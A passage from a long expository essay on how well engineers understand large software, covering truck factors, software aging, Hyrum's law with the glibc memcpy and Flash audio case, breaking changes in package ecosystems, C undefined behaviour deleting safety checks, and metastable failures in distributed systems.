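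Among 133 popular projects on GitHub, 34 percent had a truck factor of one and 31 percent had a truck factor of two. Linux had the highest, 57, even without its hardware drivers. In most of these projects, one or two people wrote much of the code and may well know most of it. Linux depends less on any one person, but each of its developers knows a smaller share of the code.

The estimate is rough. Homebrew, a program that installs other software on Apple computers, has a truck factor of 250 if its thousands of short installation recipes count as source files, and 2 if they don't. The formula also ignores time, so it can credit a file to someone who left years ago or has forgotten it. When Avelino and colleagues asked developers whether losing the people counted in the truck factor would put the project in trouble, 30 of the 57 who gave clear answers agreed at least partly. Most of those who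 disagreed said someone else could take over.

Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019), in *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, found that 315 of 1,932 popular projects had at some point lost all their key developers, meaning that none of them had made a commit for at least a year. New key developers later took over 128 of these projects (41 percent), and in 86 percent of those cases a single new person was enough. The 27 new developers who answered a question about obstacles most often mentioned lack of time, and only 3 mentioned lack of experience.

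This supports Goedecke's claim, which contradicts Naur's view, that new people can revive a program after its original programmers have left. But the researchers could only survey people who had succeeded, and the typical rescued project had just 54 files. The 187 projects that did not recover may have failed because nobody could understand the code or because nobody wanted to work on it, and the researchers can't tell which from commit records.

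In *Bus Factor In Practice*, Jabrayilzade (2022) tried to measure knowledge more directly by adding data on code reviews and meetings. This did slightly better than the commit-based method on 13 projects at the software company JetBrains. *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (2025) examines a newer complication, code written by AI. A developer who commits generated code gets full credit as its author, although the experiment by Oertel and colleagues suggests that people know such code somewhat less well than code they wrote.

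### How software ages

People can also lose their understanding of a program without leaving. In a 1994 lecture, *Software Aging*, David Parnas, who had worked out much of the theory of dividing programs into modules, argued that programs age in two ways. Users come to expect more than an unchanged program offers. Changes also age a program, because the people making them often don't know the idea behind the design. Parnas called their work "ignorant surgery" and said that after many such changes, the original designers no longer understand the program.

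The designer of a program usually has a simple concept in mind, and anyone who knows it can work out where to make a given change. Maintainers who don't know the concept make changes that violate it. From then on, people have to know both the original rules and the exceptions to understand the program. After many such changes, the designers no longer understand the program, and the maintainers never understood it. Maintainers also tend to add new code because they don't understand the old code well enough to modify it, so the program grows. They are often too busy to update the documentation.

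Parnas thought that good design, documentation and review could slow software ageing but not stop it, because stopping it would require designers to predict every future change. He argued from experience, without measurements, so his argument helps explain how a program might end up with nobody who understands it, but is weak evidence of how often this happens. Age alone doesn't cause it, since some banks have kept teams on the same COBOL programs for decades, and those programmers can know the code and its business purpose very well.

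### How France recovered its income tax program

COBOL, a business language from 1959, still runs many bank and government systems. *Enhancing COBOL Code Explanations* (2025) notes that people have often modified these systems heavily without the original developers' involvement, and that the Commonwealth Bank of Australia spent five years and $749.9 million replacing its own. That cost doesn't measure how much knowledge had been lost. The French income tax program is a better-documented case. It is written in M, a language the tax office designed for itself in 1990.

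*A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* (Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko, 2020) describes the French tax office's program, which had about 90,000 lines of tax rules in a language called M. A compiler turned these into 535,000 lines of C. Staff updated the rules every year as the law changed, but the office had lost the expertise to change M itself. By 1995 it needed calculations that combined several years' tax returns, which M could not express. Because nobody could extend M, programmers wrote a layer of C around the rules, and by 2020 this layer had reached 35,000 lines.

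The researchers wanted to replace the old compiler, so they had to find out exactly what M programs mean. The main difficulty was how M treats boxes that taxpayers leave blank. Adding a number to a blank treats the blank as zero, but adding two blanks or multiplying a number by a blank gives a blank. This is why rules contain odd-looking additions of zero. One rule adds the boxes for "single" and "married", adds zero, and reports an error if the total exceeds one. The added zero makes the total 0 when both boxes are blank, so a programmer who deleted it as pointless would change what the rule computes.

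The researchers took more than a year to work this out. They first treated the tax office's public online calculator as a black box, entering cases and comparing the results with their own. After the office published the rules, they wrote test cases for particular operations and entered those by hand. The office then let them read the compiler's source code on its premises, provided they took nothing away. Their new compiler eventually passed all of the office's private tests, and the office began moving to it.

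Experiments, source code and tests together were enough to work out what the M language does, but they are less useful for working out why. For example, M rounds a positive amount by adding 0.50005 and dropping the decimals, where most people would add 0.5, and tests can reveal that number but not why someone chose it.

The office still had a working compiler, and its staff could still make the changes they needed most often, such as the yearly changes to the tax rules. They had lost the ability to make rarer changes.

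AI systems may reduce the work such recoveries take. *AgentModernize* (2026) describes a system that reads old code and lists its business rules, each with a confidence score. The list includes rules that appear only in default values or in dependencies between modules. Someone still has to check the uncertain rules against the running system.

### When it is enough for each team to know its part

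Most engineers don't mind that nobody understands the whole system, as long as some team understands each part. Hospitals and airlines also work this way, and the arrangement is good enough for many purposes. The team that works on a module every day can usually find a bug inside it, and other teams only need to know the module's interface.

Dividing knowledge of a codebase among teams fails if a team no longer exists. Goedecke says that companies often destroy a team's knowledge of its code when they reorganize, even if everyone stays employed, because no group works with the code any more.

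It can also fail when every team is intact and competent. In the refund example, the two engineers had the facts between them but no reason to compare them, and a question about a combination of options may not belong to any team. Interfaces also leave things out. One of Levy and Feitelson's participants said that in complex enough systems there is always a situation in which the details an interface is supposed to hide begin to matter. For example, a function may use up memory or connections that another team's code needs, though its description mentions neither. (Failures between separate services often begin this way.)

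Sometimes one group cannot check what another tells it. A family-benefits agency calculates French housing benefits for more than 5.5 million recipients, partly with a COBOL program from about 1997. Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani (2022) found in *Règles, calcul et politique* that ministry officials write the rules but lack the expertise to inspect the agency's code. If the agency says it can't implement a rule, the ministry rewrites the rule. The researchers could not read the published COBOL either, so they wrote their own version from the legal texts, about 7,000 lines in two months of work or less. In the process they found mistakes in the regulations, including €459 where the text should have said €59.47. The agency's programmers may know their program well, but that doesn't help the ministries judge whether a rule is really impossible to implement.

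Finally, a team can understand all of its own code without knowing who relies on it. If separate teams maintained the wholesaler's discount function and its sales report, a change to the trade discount could make the report wrong even though each team understood its own part.

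## Users who depend on behaviour nobody promised

The wholesaler's sales report relied on the trade discount staying at 10 percent, which nobody had promised. A company can search its own codebase for that kind of reliance, but people who write a library, which is code for other programs to reuse, usually can't see most of the programs that use it. They may understand every line of the library and still not know what a change will break.

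Hyrum Wright, an engineer at Google, was improving the company's core C++ libraries and moving its systems to new infrastructure when he noticed that even the simplest change to a library could make some distant system fail. Other programs use a library through its API (application programming interface), and the API's contract is whatever its developers promise about it. Wright observed that once an API has enough users, the contract makes no difference, because "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody". Titus Winters, also at Google, named this Hyrum's law. Google's book on software engineering compares the law to entropy, since engineers can plan for it and reduce its effects but never eliminate it.

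### How a harmless speed-up breaks a caller

Suppose the delivery app has a function, `items(basket)`, that returns the items in a customer's basket. The function's documentation doesn't specify their order. Its author stores them in a list, so they happen to come out in the order the customer added them.

A programmer on another team writes an undo button. They try `items` a few times, see that the newest item always comes last, and make the button remove the last item. When a customer adds soup, rice and tea and then presses undo, the button correctly removes the tea, and it keeps working for years.

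Then the programmer who wrote `items` replaces the list with a hash table, which puts each item in a position computed from its name. The app can now find an item without searching the whole basket. The function still returns the right items and does everything its programmer promised, but it now returns them in the order rice, tea, soup, so the undo button removes the soup.

The second programmer probably never decided to rely on the order. They wrote some code, and it worked. Every implementation has many behaviours that its authors never promised, including its speed, its memory use and the exact wording of its error messages, and callers can observe these even when the programming language hides a module's internals. Wright called the behaviours that users have come to rely on the *implicit interface*, and thought that with enough users it would eventually match the whole implementation.

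Warning users doesn't reliably stop them from depending on behaviour nobody promised. Abseil's *Performance Tip of the Week #93* describes a case at Google involving GoodFastHash, a function that turns data into numbers for hash tables. Its developers wrote in a comment that they might change the algorithm from time to time. Other engineers still wrote tests that relied on the resulting order, and even production systems that used the numbers as stable labels for stored results. These dependencies delayed later improvements to the function.

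The number of users matters because even a rare habit will turn up somewhere in a large enough group. If each of *n* users independently has a probability *p* of relying on some behaviour, the probability that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* = 1/1,000, the chance that at least one user depends on the behaviour is 1 percent for 10 users, 63 percent for 1,000 and more than 99.99 percent for 10,000. But Hyrum's law is an observation rather than a theorem, and it doesn't hold for a behaviour that is of no use to anyone. In that case *p* is zero, and the chance stays at zero however many users there are.

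### The faster copy that garbled Flash audio

In September 2010, music on some websites started to sound terrible on Fedora 14, a new version of a Linux operating system (JCHuynh, *Strange sound on mp3 flash website*, 2010). The sites used Adobe's Flash browser plugin, and the same version of Flash had worked on Fedora 13.

Commenters on the report looked for the cause. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, had the same problem and pointed out that neither the kernel nor Flash had changed on his machine. Michael Young tried different versions of glibc, the library of basic C functions that most Linux programs use, and found the first one that spoiled the sound. Sitsofe Wheeler saw that this version had a faster `memcpy`, a function that copies a block of memory, and ran Flash under a tool that checks how programs use memory. Flash was copying 1,280 bytes to a place that began 1,024 bytes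 lower in memory, so the last 256 bytes of the destination were also the first 256 bytes of the source.

The old `memcpy` started copying at the low end, so it copied the beginning of the source before overwriting it. On some processors the new version started at the high end, so it overwrote those 256 bytes before copying them. According to the manual, programmers should not use `memcpy` on overlapping blocks, but should use a similar function called `memmove`. The C standard leaves the result of an overlapping `memcpy` undefined. Adobe's programmers had broken the rule, but their code had worked with the old version.

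Andreas Schwab, who looked after glibc for Fedora, told users to take the problem up with Adobe and blamed software that violated well-known rules. Torvalds answered that bugs happen, and that kernel developers try to preserve even unintended behaviour if people depend on it, unless they have a major reason not to. In his quick tests, the new `memcpy` was not clearly faster than a simple replacement. Another developer, Jakub Jelinek, replied that a faster `memcpy` ought to help a lot of programs.

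Schwab was right about who had broken the rule, but the rule wasn't enough to predict what the change would do. The glibc developers could read all of `memcpy` and predict the result of any particular call, but they could not tell from it which programs made overlapping calls, and Adobe did not publish Flash's source code. So they could not change the function safely. The failure was much easier to explain afterwards, and volunteers found the cause in about six weeks without Flash's source code.

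### How often updates break other programs

Many library authors use *semantic versioning* to warn people about incompatible changes. Each version has three numbers, such as 4.17.21. A *major* release, which raises the first number, may break programs that use the library, while *minor* and *patch* releases, which raise the second and third numbers respectively, should not.

Venturini, Cogo and colleagues (2023), in *I depended on you and you broke me*, measured how often changes to packages on npm, the main collection of JavaScript packages, break other packages that use them. They took a random sample of 384 packages that used other packages and had their own tests. For each release, they worked out which versions of the other packages it would have used at the time, and ran the tests if any of those had changed. Of 3,230 releases, 1,276 failed, and the researchers examined every failure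 by hand. A change in another package caused the failure in 450 releases (13.9 percent of the 3,230), which came from 45 of the 384 packages (11.7 percent). About 44 percent of the breaking changes came in minor releases and another 44 percent in patches.

In *Breaking Bad?* (2021), Ochoa, Degueule and colleagues compared compiled code before and after 119,879 upgrades of Java libraries in the Maven Central repository, looking for interface changes that could stop an already compiled program from working. They found such changes in 20.1 percent of minor and patch upgrades, though the share fell from 67.7 percent in 2005 to 16.0 percent in 2018. Only 7.9 percent of the programs they sampled would have broken, since most of the others did not use the part that changed.

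People often update several versions at once, which is riskier. For *Understanding Breaking Changes in the Wild* (2023), Jayasuriya, Terragni and colleagues took 18,415 Java packages and moved their outdated libraries to the latest version, one library at a time. Of the updates they could apply automatically, 11.6 percent caused compilation errors, compared with 4.35 percent when moving up by a single version.

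Neither Java study tests Hyrum's law, which is about behaviour that nobody promised. Both studies looked for changes to the declared interface, such as a missing function or a different type of result, and those changes break a promise when they appear in a minor release. The researchers' tools would have missed the changes to `items` and `memcpy`, which kept the same names, inputs and types of output.

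Running tests, as Venturini and colleagues did, can reveal changes in behaviour. One of their cases fits the law very well. A new version of terser, a tool that processes JavaScript code, started putting an extra pair of parentheses around some functions. The code still did the same thing, but another package's test failed because it compared the exact text.

But a change in behaviour can also remove something a library's developers offered on purpose. *Who Broke Me?* (2026), a paper on AI agents that repair such breaks, gives an example from the JavaScript library lodash. In version 3, programmers could use its `sample` function to get three random elements of a list. In version 4, the function ignores the number and returns one element, so programmers have to call a new function to get three. After a chat program for coffee-shop polls upgraded, its list of venues was empty. Its programmers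 at least had a warning in the version number, since this was a major upgrade.

Venturini and colleagues could not distinguish broken promises from unusual uses of a package, because few packages have a formal specification. Better tools alone may not solve this. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 97 studies, found that existing methods accurately detect changes to the declared interface but catch only some changes in behaviour. Nobody seems to know what share of breaks involves behaviour nobody promised.

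The word "all" in the law is probably too strong. *API Beauty is in the eye of the Clients* (Harrand, Benelallam and colleagues, 2019) studied the 94 most popular libraries on Maven Central because earlier research had found that programs use only a few features of most APIs. *Understanding API Usage and Testing* (2025) summarizes the result: an API's users sometimes do collectively use everything in it, but most APIs could shrink a lot and still serve most users. *Towards Supporting Open Source Library Maintainers with Community-Based Analytics* (2025) looked at 50 projects per library and found that they used an average of only 16 percent of its functions. But in one library, 1,085 of the 1,308 functions in use were each used by only one project, so a larger sample would presumably have shown more functions in use.

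These studies count functions that people offered deliberately, so they provide little evidence about unpromised behaviour. The law is also hard to refute, because its defenders can always reply that a library didn't have enough users. The cases support a weaker but more useful claim, that developers can't assume nobody relies on a behaviour just because they never promised it.

### Ways to limit the damage

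One remedy is to make a behaviour too unreliable for anyone to depend on. In the programming language Go, a *map* stores values under names, and the language's rules did not specify the order in which a loop goes through them. The order differed between types of hardware, so a test could always pass on one machine and fail on another. In version 1, released in 2012, Go's developers deliberately made the order unpredictable, even between two runs of the same loop, so that programmers would notice early if they had mistakenly relied on it. The developers found a few such mistakes in Go's own standard library.

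A year later, Go still iterated over maps with eight or fewer entries in a consistent order. ianlancetaylor (2013), in *runtime*, proposed randomizing these too, writing that people unknowingly relied on the order and then reported that their tests failed with a second Go compiler. One developer objected that the developers would be going out of their way to prove a point. Another replied that the earlier randomizing had exposed a lot of badly written tests. The developers made the change, although it produced at most eight different orders.

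Google did the same for Java, as one of its engineers describes in *Hash ordering and Hyrum's Law*. When the company upgraded Java, thousands of places in its code might have depended on the order of items in a hash table. Asking every team to fix its code would have worked only until the next upgrade. The developers of JUnit, a testing tool, had solved the same problem by promising the old order. Google randomized the order instead, so its teams had to repair the broken tests only once.

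Randomizing works when several behaviours are equally good, as with the order of items in a hash table, but nobody wants a function to take a random amount of time. Users can also come to depend on the randomness. Google's book mentions code that uses hash-table order as a random-number generator and would break if that order became stable.

Another remedy is to keep a library and all its callers in one repository, as Google largely does. An engineer can then find every caller and run its tests before committing a change to the library. If the tests pass, that comes close to showing that nobody relies on the old behaviour, but the tests may not check it. *Understanding API Usage and Testing* cites a study of npm which found that callers' tests can cover at most 47 percent of a package's code. A shared repository also doesn't help with outside users such as Adobe, whose tests the glibc developers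 could not have run.

Developers can also release a change to a small share of users first and watch for failures. A small trial easily misses rare kinds of reliance. If one user in 1,000 relies on the old behaviour, a trial with 100 users has about a 90 percent chance of including none of them. Some failures take years to appear. Venturini and colleagues describe a package that changed the type of object one of its functions returned in November 2015. Nothing broke until August 2018, when the developers of another package made a check stricter.

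Finally, authors can keep the old behaviour for the programs that already depend on it. In the glibc bug discussion *memcpy acts randomly (and differently) with overlapping areas*, Torvalds (2011) asked the developers to make `memcpy` handle overlapping blocks correctly for everyone. The developers chose a compromise in which already compiled programs would get a `memcpy` that handles overlaps, while newly compiled ones would get the fast version. That rescued Flash, but a programmer who recompiled an old program without changing it could bring the bug back. Torvalds argued that testing might not reveal the bug, because glibc picks a version of `memcpy` to suit the processor, and the developer's machine may not behave like the user's. He added that he had once made the same mistake himself in the version-control program Git.

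## Undefined behaviour in C: what programmers mean and what compilers assume

Flash's sound broke because glibc's developers had replaced `memcpy`. A C program can also start to behave differently with the same source code and libraries if someone compiles it with a newer compiler or a different setting. The compiler may even leave out a safety check written in the source. Compiler developers don't regard this as a bug, because the C standard allows it.

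### What the C standard leaves open

The C standard leaves behaviour open in three ways. If a behaviour is *implementation-defined*, each compiler's developers choose what happens and must document their choice. For example, they choose the number of bits in an `int`, C's ordinary whole-number type. If a behaviour is *unspecified*, the compiler can use any of several possibilities, and the choice need not be documented. For example, a function's two arguments can be evaluated in either order. In these two cases the program continues with a legitimate result.

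The standard "imposes no requirements" on *undefined* behaviour, so a program that has it may crash, produce a plausible wrong answer, or do what the programmer intended. *Ghosts and Demons* (Uecker, 2026) reports that the 2023 version of the standard lists 221 undefined behaviours. They include dividing by zero, reading past the end of an array, and ending a source file without a newline.

The C standard leaves some behaviour undefined partly for historical reasons. *Exploiting Undefined Behavior in C/C++ Programs for Optimization* (Popescu and Lopes, 2025) explains that C's designers wanted programs to run fast on every computer of the time, so that an addition, for example, would need only one machine instruction. But processors handled unusual cases differently, and some still do. *Towards Optimization-Safe Systems* (Wang, Zeldovich and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of shifting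 the 32-bit number 1 left by 32 places, which produces 0 on an ARM processor and 1 on an x86 processor. If the standard required either answer, compilers for the other processor would have to add instructions to every shift. Other errors, such as reading past the end of an array, are mistakes on every processor, but detecting them would slow programs down because the program would have to check its position before each access. The standard leaves it to programmers to avoid all of these cases.

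Compiler developers later found that they could use this freedom to make programs faster. As Wang and colleagues put it, a compiler may replace a program *P* with another program *P′* if, for every input, one of these is true:

- *P* and *P′* give the same result, and neither does anything undefined.
- *P* does something undefined, in which case *P′* may do anything.

A compiler can therefore ignore every input that would lead to undefined behaviour.

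### An overflow check that the compiler deletes

Suppose a programmer at a bank writes a function that raises a customer's credit limit by 100. If the new limit is too large to store, the function should return −1 to signal an error.

```c
int raise_limit(int x) {
    if (x + 100 < x)
        return -1;
    return x + 100;
}
```

On most computers an `int` has 32 bits and can't be larger than 2,147,483,647. The programmer knows that when a sum exceeds this, the processor wraps it around to the negative numbers. If `x` is 2,147,483,600, the processor computes `x + 100` as −2,147,483,596. That is less than `x`, so the check should catch the overflow.

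The compiler can reason about the check as follows:

1. If `x` is at most 2,147,483,547, the sum fits in an `int` and is larger than `x`, so the condition is false.
2. If `x` is larger than that, the sum overflows. Overflow of an `int` is undefined, so any outcome is allowed, including the one where the condition counts as false.
3. The condition can therefore be false for every `x`, and the compiler can delete the check along with `return -1`.

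Only `return x + 100` is left. Given 2,147,483,600, the processor wraps around as the programmer expected, and the customer's new limit is −2,147,483,596. Each step follows from the standard, but the result is what the programmer wrote the check to prevent. The programmer could safely have written `x > INT_MAX - 100`, where `INT_MAX` is the largest `int`, because that comparison never overflows.

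Programmers have long complained about this. In *Bug 30475*, felix-gcc (2007) reported that the compiler GCC had removed a very similar check, although the check worked for `unsigned int`. The standard requires that type, which has no negative numbers, to wrap around. In a later comment, ian (2007) replied that felix-gcc was treating signed overflow as implementation-defined when it is undefined.

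Whether a compiler deletes the check also depends on its optimization setting. Guninski (2019), in *Controversy and exploitability of gcc issue 30475*, found that another compiler, Clang, kept the check with optimization turned off and deleted it at a high optimization setting. Wang and colleagues tried a check of this form on twelve compilers, and eight deleted it at some setting, including two that did so even at their lowest. A version of GCC from 2001 already deleted it.

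### The null check that vanished from the Linux kernel

In 2009, these lines in a Linux driver for virtual network devices turned out to be a security hole:

```c
struct sock *sk = tun->sk;
if (!tun)
    return POLLERR;
```

Here `tun` is a pointer, a variable that holds the memory address of an object. A *null* pointer holds a special value, in practice address zero, which means there is no object. The first line reads the object's `sk` field. The next two lines return an error if `tun` is null. The programmer put these steps in the wrong order, so the code uses the pointer before checking it.

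The check has an effect only if `tun` is null. In that case, the first line has already triggered undefined behaviour, so the rest of the function may do anything. GCC therefore deleted the check.

The programmer's mistake should have been fairly harmless. Wang and colleagues explain that Linux normally blocks access to memory at address zero, so reading through a null pointer just stops the process. Attackers could sometimes get around this and put their own data at address zero. The read would then succeed, but the check would have caught the null pointer and returned an error. Without the check, the kernel went on to use the attacker's data, and the attacker could gain privileges they weren't supposed to have.

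GCC's developers had announced this optimization ten years earlier, with an example and an option to turn it off (GCC, 1999). The kernel's developers later adopted that option. But a reviewer who read only the driver would have seen a null pointer check and might reasonably have believed that the running kernel had it too.

Testing can be just as misleading. The database program Postgres divided one signed 64-bit integer by another and then checked whether the result had overflowed. The division overflows only when −2^63 is divided by −1, because the largest signed 64-bit integer is 2^63 − 1. The developers tested that case in 2006 and decided it was fine. Wang and colleagues think the developers used a 32-bit x86 processor, where a library function did the division and the result wrapped around. On a 64-bit x86 processor, the division instruction stops the program instead, so a single query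 could crash the server.

Wang and colleagues proposed a simple fix, but the Postgres developers preferred their own, which also depended on undefined behaviour. None of the twelve compilers deleted the new check. The researchers called such code a *time bomb* because a future compiler might delete it.

### What C programmers think their compilers do

Undefined behaviour would matter less if programmers agreed about what their code means. *Into the Depths of C* reports a 2015 survey by Memarian, Matthiesen and colleagues, who recruited participants mainly through mailing lists for compiler and operating-system developers. Of the 323 people who responded, 230 said they had expertise in C systems programming and 64 said they had expertise in compiler internals.

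One question asked what happens, with a current mainstream compiler, when a program reads a variable that it has never given a value:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Undefined behaviour, so the compiler may do anything to the program | 43% |
| Any calculation that uses the value becomes unpredictable | 13% |
| An arbitrary value, which may differ if the program reads it again | 6% |
| An arbitrary value that stays the same | 35% |

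Someone who believes the value stays the same will expect a program that prints it twice to print the same number both times. The 35 percent may have been right about the compilers they used, since the question was about compilers and not the standard. The researchers concluded that GCC, Clang and Microsoft's compiler did not use all the freedom the standard gave them here at the time. But several compiler developers described the value as unpredictable, while a significant number of programmers relied on it being stable.

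Another question was about comparing the addresses of two separate objects with `<`. One use is to avoid deadlock. If every part of a program that needs two locks takes the one with the lower address first, no two parts can each hold the lock the other is waiting for. The standard prohibits the comparison, yet 60 percent of respondents said that it works in normal compilers, and 33 percent knew of real code that relies on it. Another 12 percent knew of such code but thought it shouldn't rely on the comparison. As Hyrum's law predicts, programmers depend on behaviour that the standard does not guarantee.

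People who answer a technical survey on a mailing list are not a random sample, but they probably know C better than most C programmers. Memarian and colleagues also found the standard itself unclear on 39 of the 85 questions they listed about how C treats pointers and memory.

They also give an example that doesn't fit the usual picture of memory as a row of numbered boxes. A program has two variables, `x` and `y`, which happen to be next to each other in memory. The pointer `p` points just past the end of `x`, and `q` points to `y`. The program confirms that `p` and `q` contain the same address, stores 11 through `p`, and prints the number at each pointer. When compiled with GCC, it prints 11 for `p` and 2, the old value of `y`, for `q`. GCC apparently assumed that a pointer made from `x` can't be used to change `y`.

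### How much code is affected

Wang and colleagues wrote Stack, a tool that looks for code a compiler can silently discard. Stack simplifies a program twice, first without assuming that undefined behaviour never happens and then with that assumption. It reports any code that disappears or changes only the second time.

Developers confirmed and fixed 160 bugs in the programs the researchers examined, including 32 in the Linux kernel. The researchers then ran Stack on a whole release of Debian, a collection of free software based on Linux. Stack reported at least one piece of such code in 3,471 (40 percent) of the 8,575 packages that contained C or C++.

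Nobody checked all of those reports by hand, but the researchers did go through the ones for Kerberos and Postgres. In Kerberos, which verifies who is logging in, all 11 reports were real bugs, and an attacker could exploit one of them over a network. A report doesn't mean that current compilers delete the code. Of the 68 reports in Postgres, 26 were about code that current compilers keep but future ones might delete, and only 4 were about useless checks. Stack also missed 3 of 10 known examples, so it may have overlooked some affected packages.

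More recently, Ruohonen and Sierszecki (2026), in *Undefined Behavior in C and C++*, recompiled a Linux desktop with a compiler option that adds checks that log a warning when a program does something undefined. They then did 59 ordinary tasks, such as logging in, opening a PDF and adding 2 and 2 on the calculator. Thirty-six of the tasks produced at least one warning. They counted 10,914 warnings, each for a different line of source code, from 32 programs and libraries.

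The problem is probably less serious than this number suggests. About 98 percent of the warnings came from one library in the Mesa graphics software. Most were also of a single type, in which a C++ object doesn't seem to have the hidden pointer used to find its functions. So many similar warnings from one library may well have a common cause. The other 31 programs and libraries produced 191 warnings between them, and overflow of the kind in `raise_limit` was rare.

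Ruohonen and Sierszecki did not verify the warnings, and they presume that some were false alarms. Even a correct warning shows only that a program did something undefined, which may have had no visible effect. But the checks also miss many kinds of undefined behaviour. Firefox and LibreOffice would not compile with them, so the experiment left out two of the largest programs on a typical Linux desktop.

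Neither study shows how often a compiler turns undefined behaviour into a security problem. For *CISB-Bench*, Pradhan, Saini and colleagues (2026) collected 429 small C programs from bug reports about GCC and LLVM, the compiler project that includes Clang. They judged that the compiler had introduced a security bug in 280 of them, but put only 25 of those in the category for compilers making undefined behaviour in the source more dangerous. Other categories cover compilers leaving out a protection the programmer had asked for, or mishandling the order of operations in concurrent programs.

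Two reviewers agreed for 86 percent of the programs on whether there was such a bug, but for only 59 percent on its category. The researchers chose programs that looked relevant to security, so the collection can't show how common these bugs are. It does show that undefined behaviour is not the only reason a binary may fail to do what its source seems to require. Compilers are also large programs with bugs of their own.

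### How much speed the optimizations buy

Compiler developers have usually defended these optimizations on grounds of speed. In the 2007 dispute, ian objected that making overflow wrap around had slowed a well-known set of test programs. The gain is sometimes large. Popescu and Lopes describe a loop that runs up to 40 percent faster on some processors if the compiler can assume its counter never overflows.

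They also measured the effect on whole programs. They modified LLVM to let them stop it from exploiting each of 18 kinds of undefined behaviour, compiled 24 programs with a total of 7.3 million lines, and ran 129 speed tests on Intel, AMD and ARM processors. On average, the optimizations that relied on undefined behaviour made little difference to speed, and some programs ran faster without them.

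One exception was a program for reading data files, which became 13 percent slower but recovered when the compiler optimized all its files together instead of one at a time. Of the 12 large changes the researchers analysed in detail, only two were slowdowns they thought ordinary compiler techniques couldn't repair, and these were 3 and 4 percent. Other programs might slow down more, and the researchers tested only one compiler. But the results suggest that compilers could keep checks like the one in `raise_limit` with little loss of speed. Defining what happens when a program reads past the end of an array would still slow programs considerably.

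### Languages without this problem

These problems are largely a defect of C and C++, and have little to do with whether engineers understand written software in general. The Java standard requires integers to wrap around, so a Java version of `raise_limit` would do what its author meant. Python integers can grow as large as memory allows, so the sum would never overflow. Both languages also check for reads past the end of an array. Their designers accepted some loss of speed so that a program's meaning would depend less on the compiler.

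The committees in charge of C and C++ are moving in the same direction. By August 2026, according to Uecker, the C committee had voted for changes to the next version that remove 45 undefined behaviours, including the one about the missing newline. Overflow and the use of null pointers are still on the list. *C++26* (2026) describes similar reductions in C++, but a new annex that lists the known cases in that language runs to 110 pages, as Meeting C++ notes in *One of the best C++29 features is already available?*

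Much existing software is still exposed to undefined behaviour. The Linux kernel is mostly C and Chromium is mostly C++, and about half of the 17,432 Debian packages that Wang and colleagues started with contained C or C++. Programs in safer languages also depend on such code. Python's standard interpreter is written in C, and five of the 160 bugs that developers fixed were in it.

In the dispute over whether anyone understands large software, Welsh's answer to Langdon was that people can directly inspect and understand the source code. For most lines of a C program, that is true. But if an operation may be undefined, even someone who knows the standard by heart can conclude only that anything might happen. To predict what `raise_limit` returns for 2,147,483,600, an engineer has to know which compiler the bank uses, in which version and with which settings, or else run the function or read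 the binary. (A compiler with a mathematical proof of correctness wouldn't help, since such proofs cover only programs that do nothing undefined.)

It is easier to explain the behaviour after the fact. Once someone notices a negative credit limit, an engineer can look at the machine instructions, see that the check is missing and work out why the C standard allowed the compiler to remove it. Ruling out behaviour in advance is harder. An auditor who read the source of `raise_limit` might conclude that it never turns a positive limit into a number below −1, but the compiled program the bank runs can do so. Premise 1, already weakened to the claim that engineers can find out what a given piece of code does, therefore needs the further qualification that reading the code is not always enough.

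## Failures of distributed systems that no single component contains

An engineer who has read the source code and the binary of every program in a large service may still be unable to predict what the whole service will do. A delivery app with millions of customers, for example, runs as a *distributed system*, in which programs on many machines work together by sending each other messages. Sometimes such a system has an *emergent* failure, in which the service fails even though every program does what its programmers wrote it to do.

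Many outages are simpler than emergent failures, in which a reviewer could compare each component with its own specification and find nothing wrong. Suppose the app's payment program divides by the number of items in an order and crashes when the basket is empty. If every other program waits for payments, the whole app stops, but the cause is an ordinary bug that someone could find by reading only the payment program. The distinction is not sharp, because specifications often leave out how much delay or load a component must tolerate, and after an outage engineers may decide that a component should have tolerated more.

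### Why timing makes these systems hard to predict

Suppose two customers tip the same driver at almost the same moment, one €5 and the other €3, and a different server handles each tip. The driver's balance is €100. Each server reads the balance, adds its tip and writes the result back. If one server finishes before the other starts, the driver ends up with €108. If both read the balance before either writes, the driver ends up with €105 or €103, depending on which server writes last. Programmers call this a *race condition* because the result depends on the order in which the servers read and write.

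Each server takes its three steps in order, but the steps of the two servers can mix. To fix an order for all six steps, it is enough to choose which three of the six places belong to one server, so there are 6!/(3! × 3!) = 20 orders. Only two of them give €108. In general, a sequence of *m* steps and a sequence of *n* steps can run in

(*m* + *n*)! / (*m*! × *n*!)

different orders. Two sequences of 10 steps have 184,756 orders, and two sequences of 20 steps have about 138 billion.

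Some of these orders are much more likely than others. If each server needs only a thousandth of a second, the two will rarely overlap, and a test will almost always end with €108. Programmers can rule out most orders with a *lock*, which makes one process wait until another has finished. This prevents the races they have thought of, but they can't rely on tests to reveal the others.

### Overload that outlasts its cause

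Some emergent failures sustain themselves. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) calls a failure *metastable* if a system stays overloaded after the trigger is gone. Bronson and colleagues reviewed ten years of experience with very large systems and found that this can happen without any hardware failure, configuration error or software bug, and that the root cause is often a feature meant to make the system more efficient or reliable.

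Retrying is one such feature. If a program gets no answer to a request, it sends the request again, which is sensible when a message has simply got lost. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, give the example of a service that can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. Suppose that senders wait one second for an answer and then try once more:

1. Another job on the same machines slows the service down, so that it can handle only 600 requests a second.
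2. The queue grows by 100 requests a second. After six seconds it holds 600 requests, and a new request has to wait a full second.
3. Senders stop waiting and send their requests again, so the load doubles to 1,400.
4. The other job ends, and the service can again handle 1,000 requests a second. But 1,400 now arrive, so the queue keeps growing.

The service is now working at full speed, but almost all of its work is wasted because the sender has stopped waiting by the time the service reaches a request. New requests time out too, so the load stays at 1,400. If the other job had ended after five seconds, the queue would have cleared and nobody would have noticed a problem.

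Huang and colleagues also worked out that, in the simplest case, a service with capacity *C* always recovers from overload if senders try each request at most *w* times and its normal load is below *C*/*w*. With two tries, the limit for the service in the example is 500 requests a second. To end the overload, engineers would therefore have to let in fewer than 500 customers a second, although the service normally handles 700 without trouble. With three tries the limit is 333, and with unlimited tries recovery isn't guaranteed at any load.

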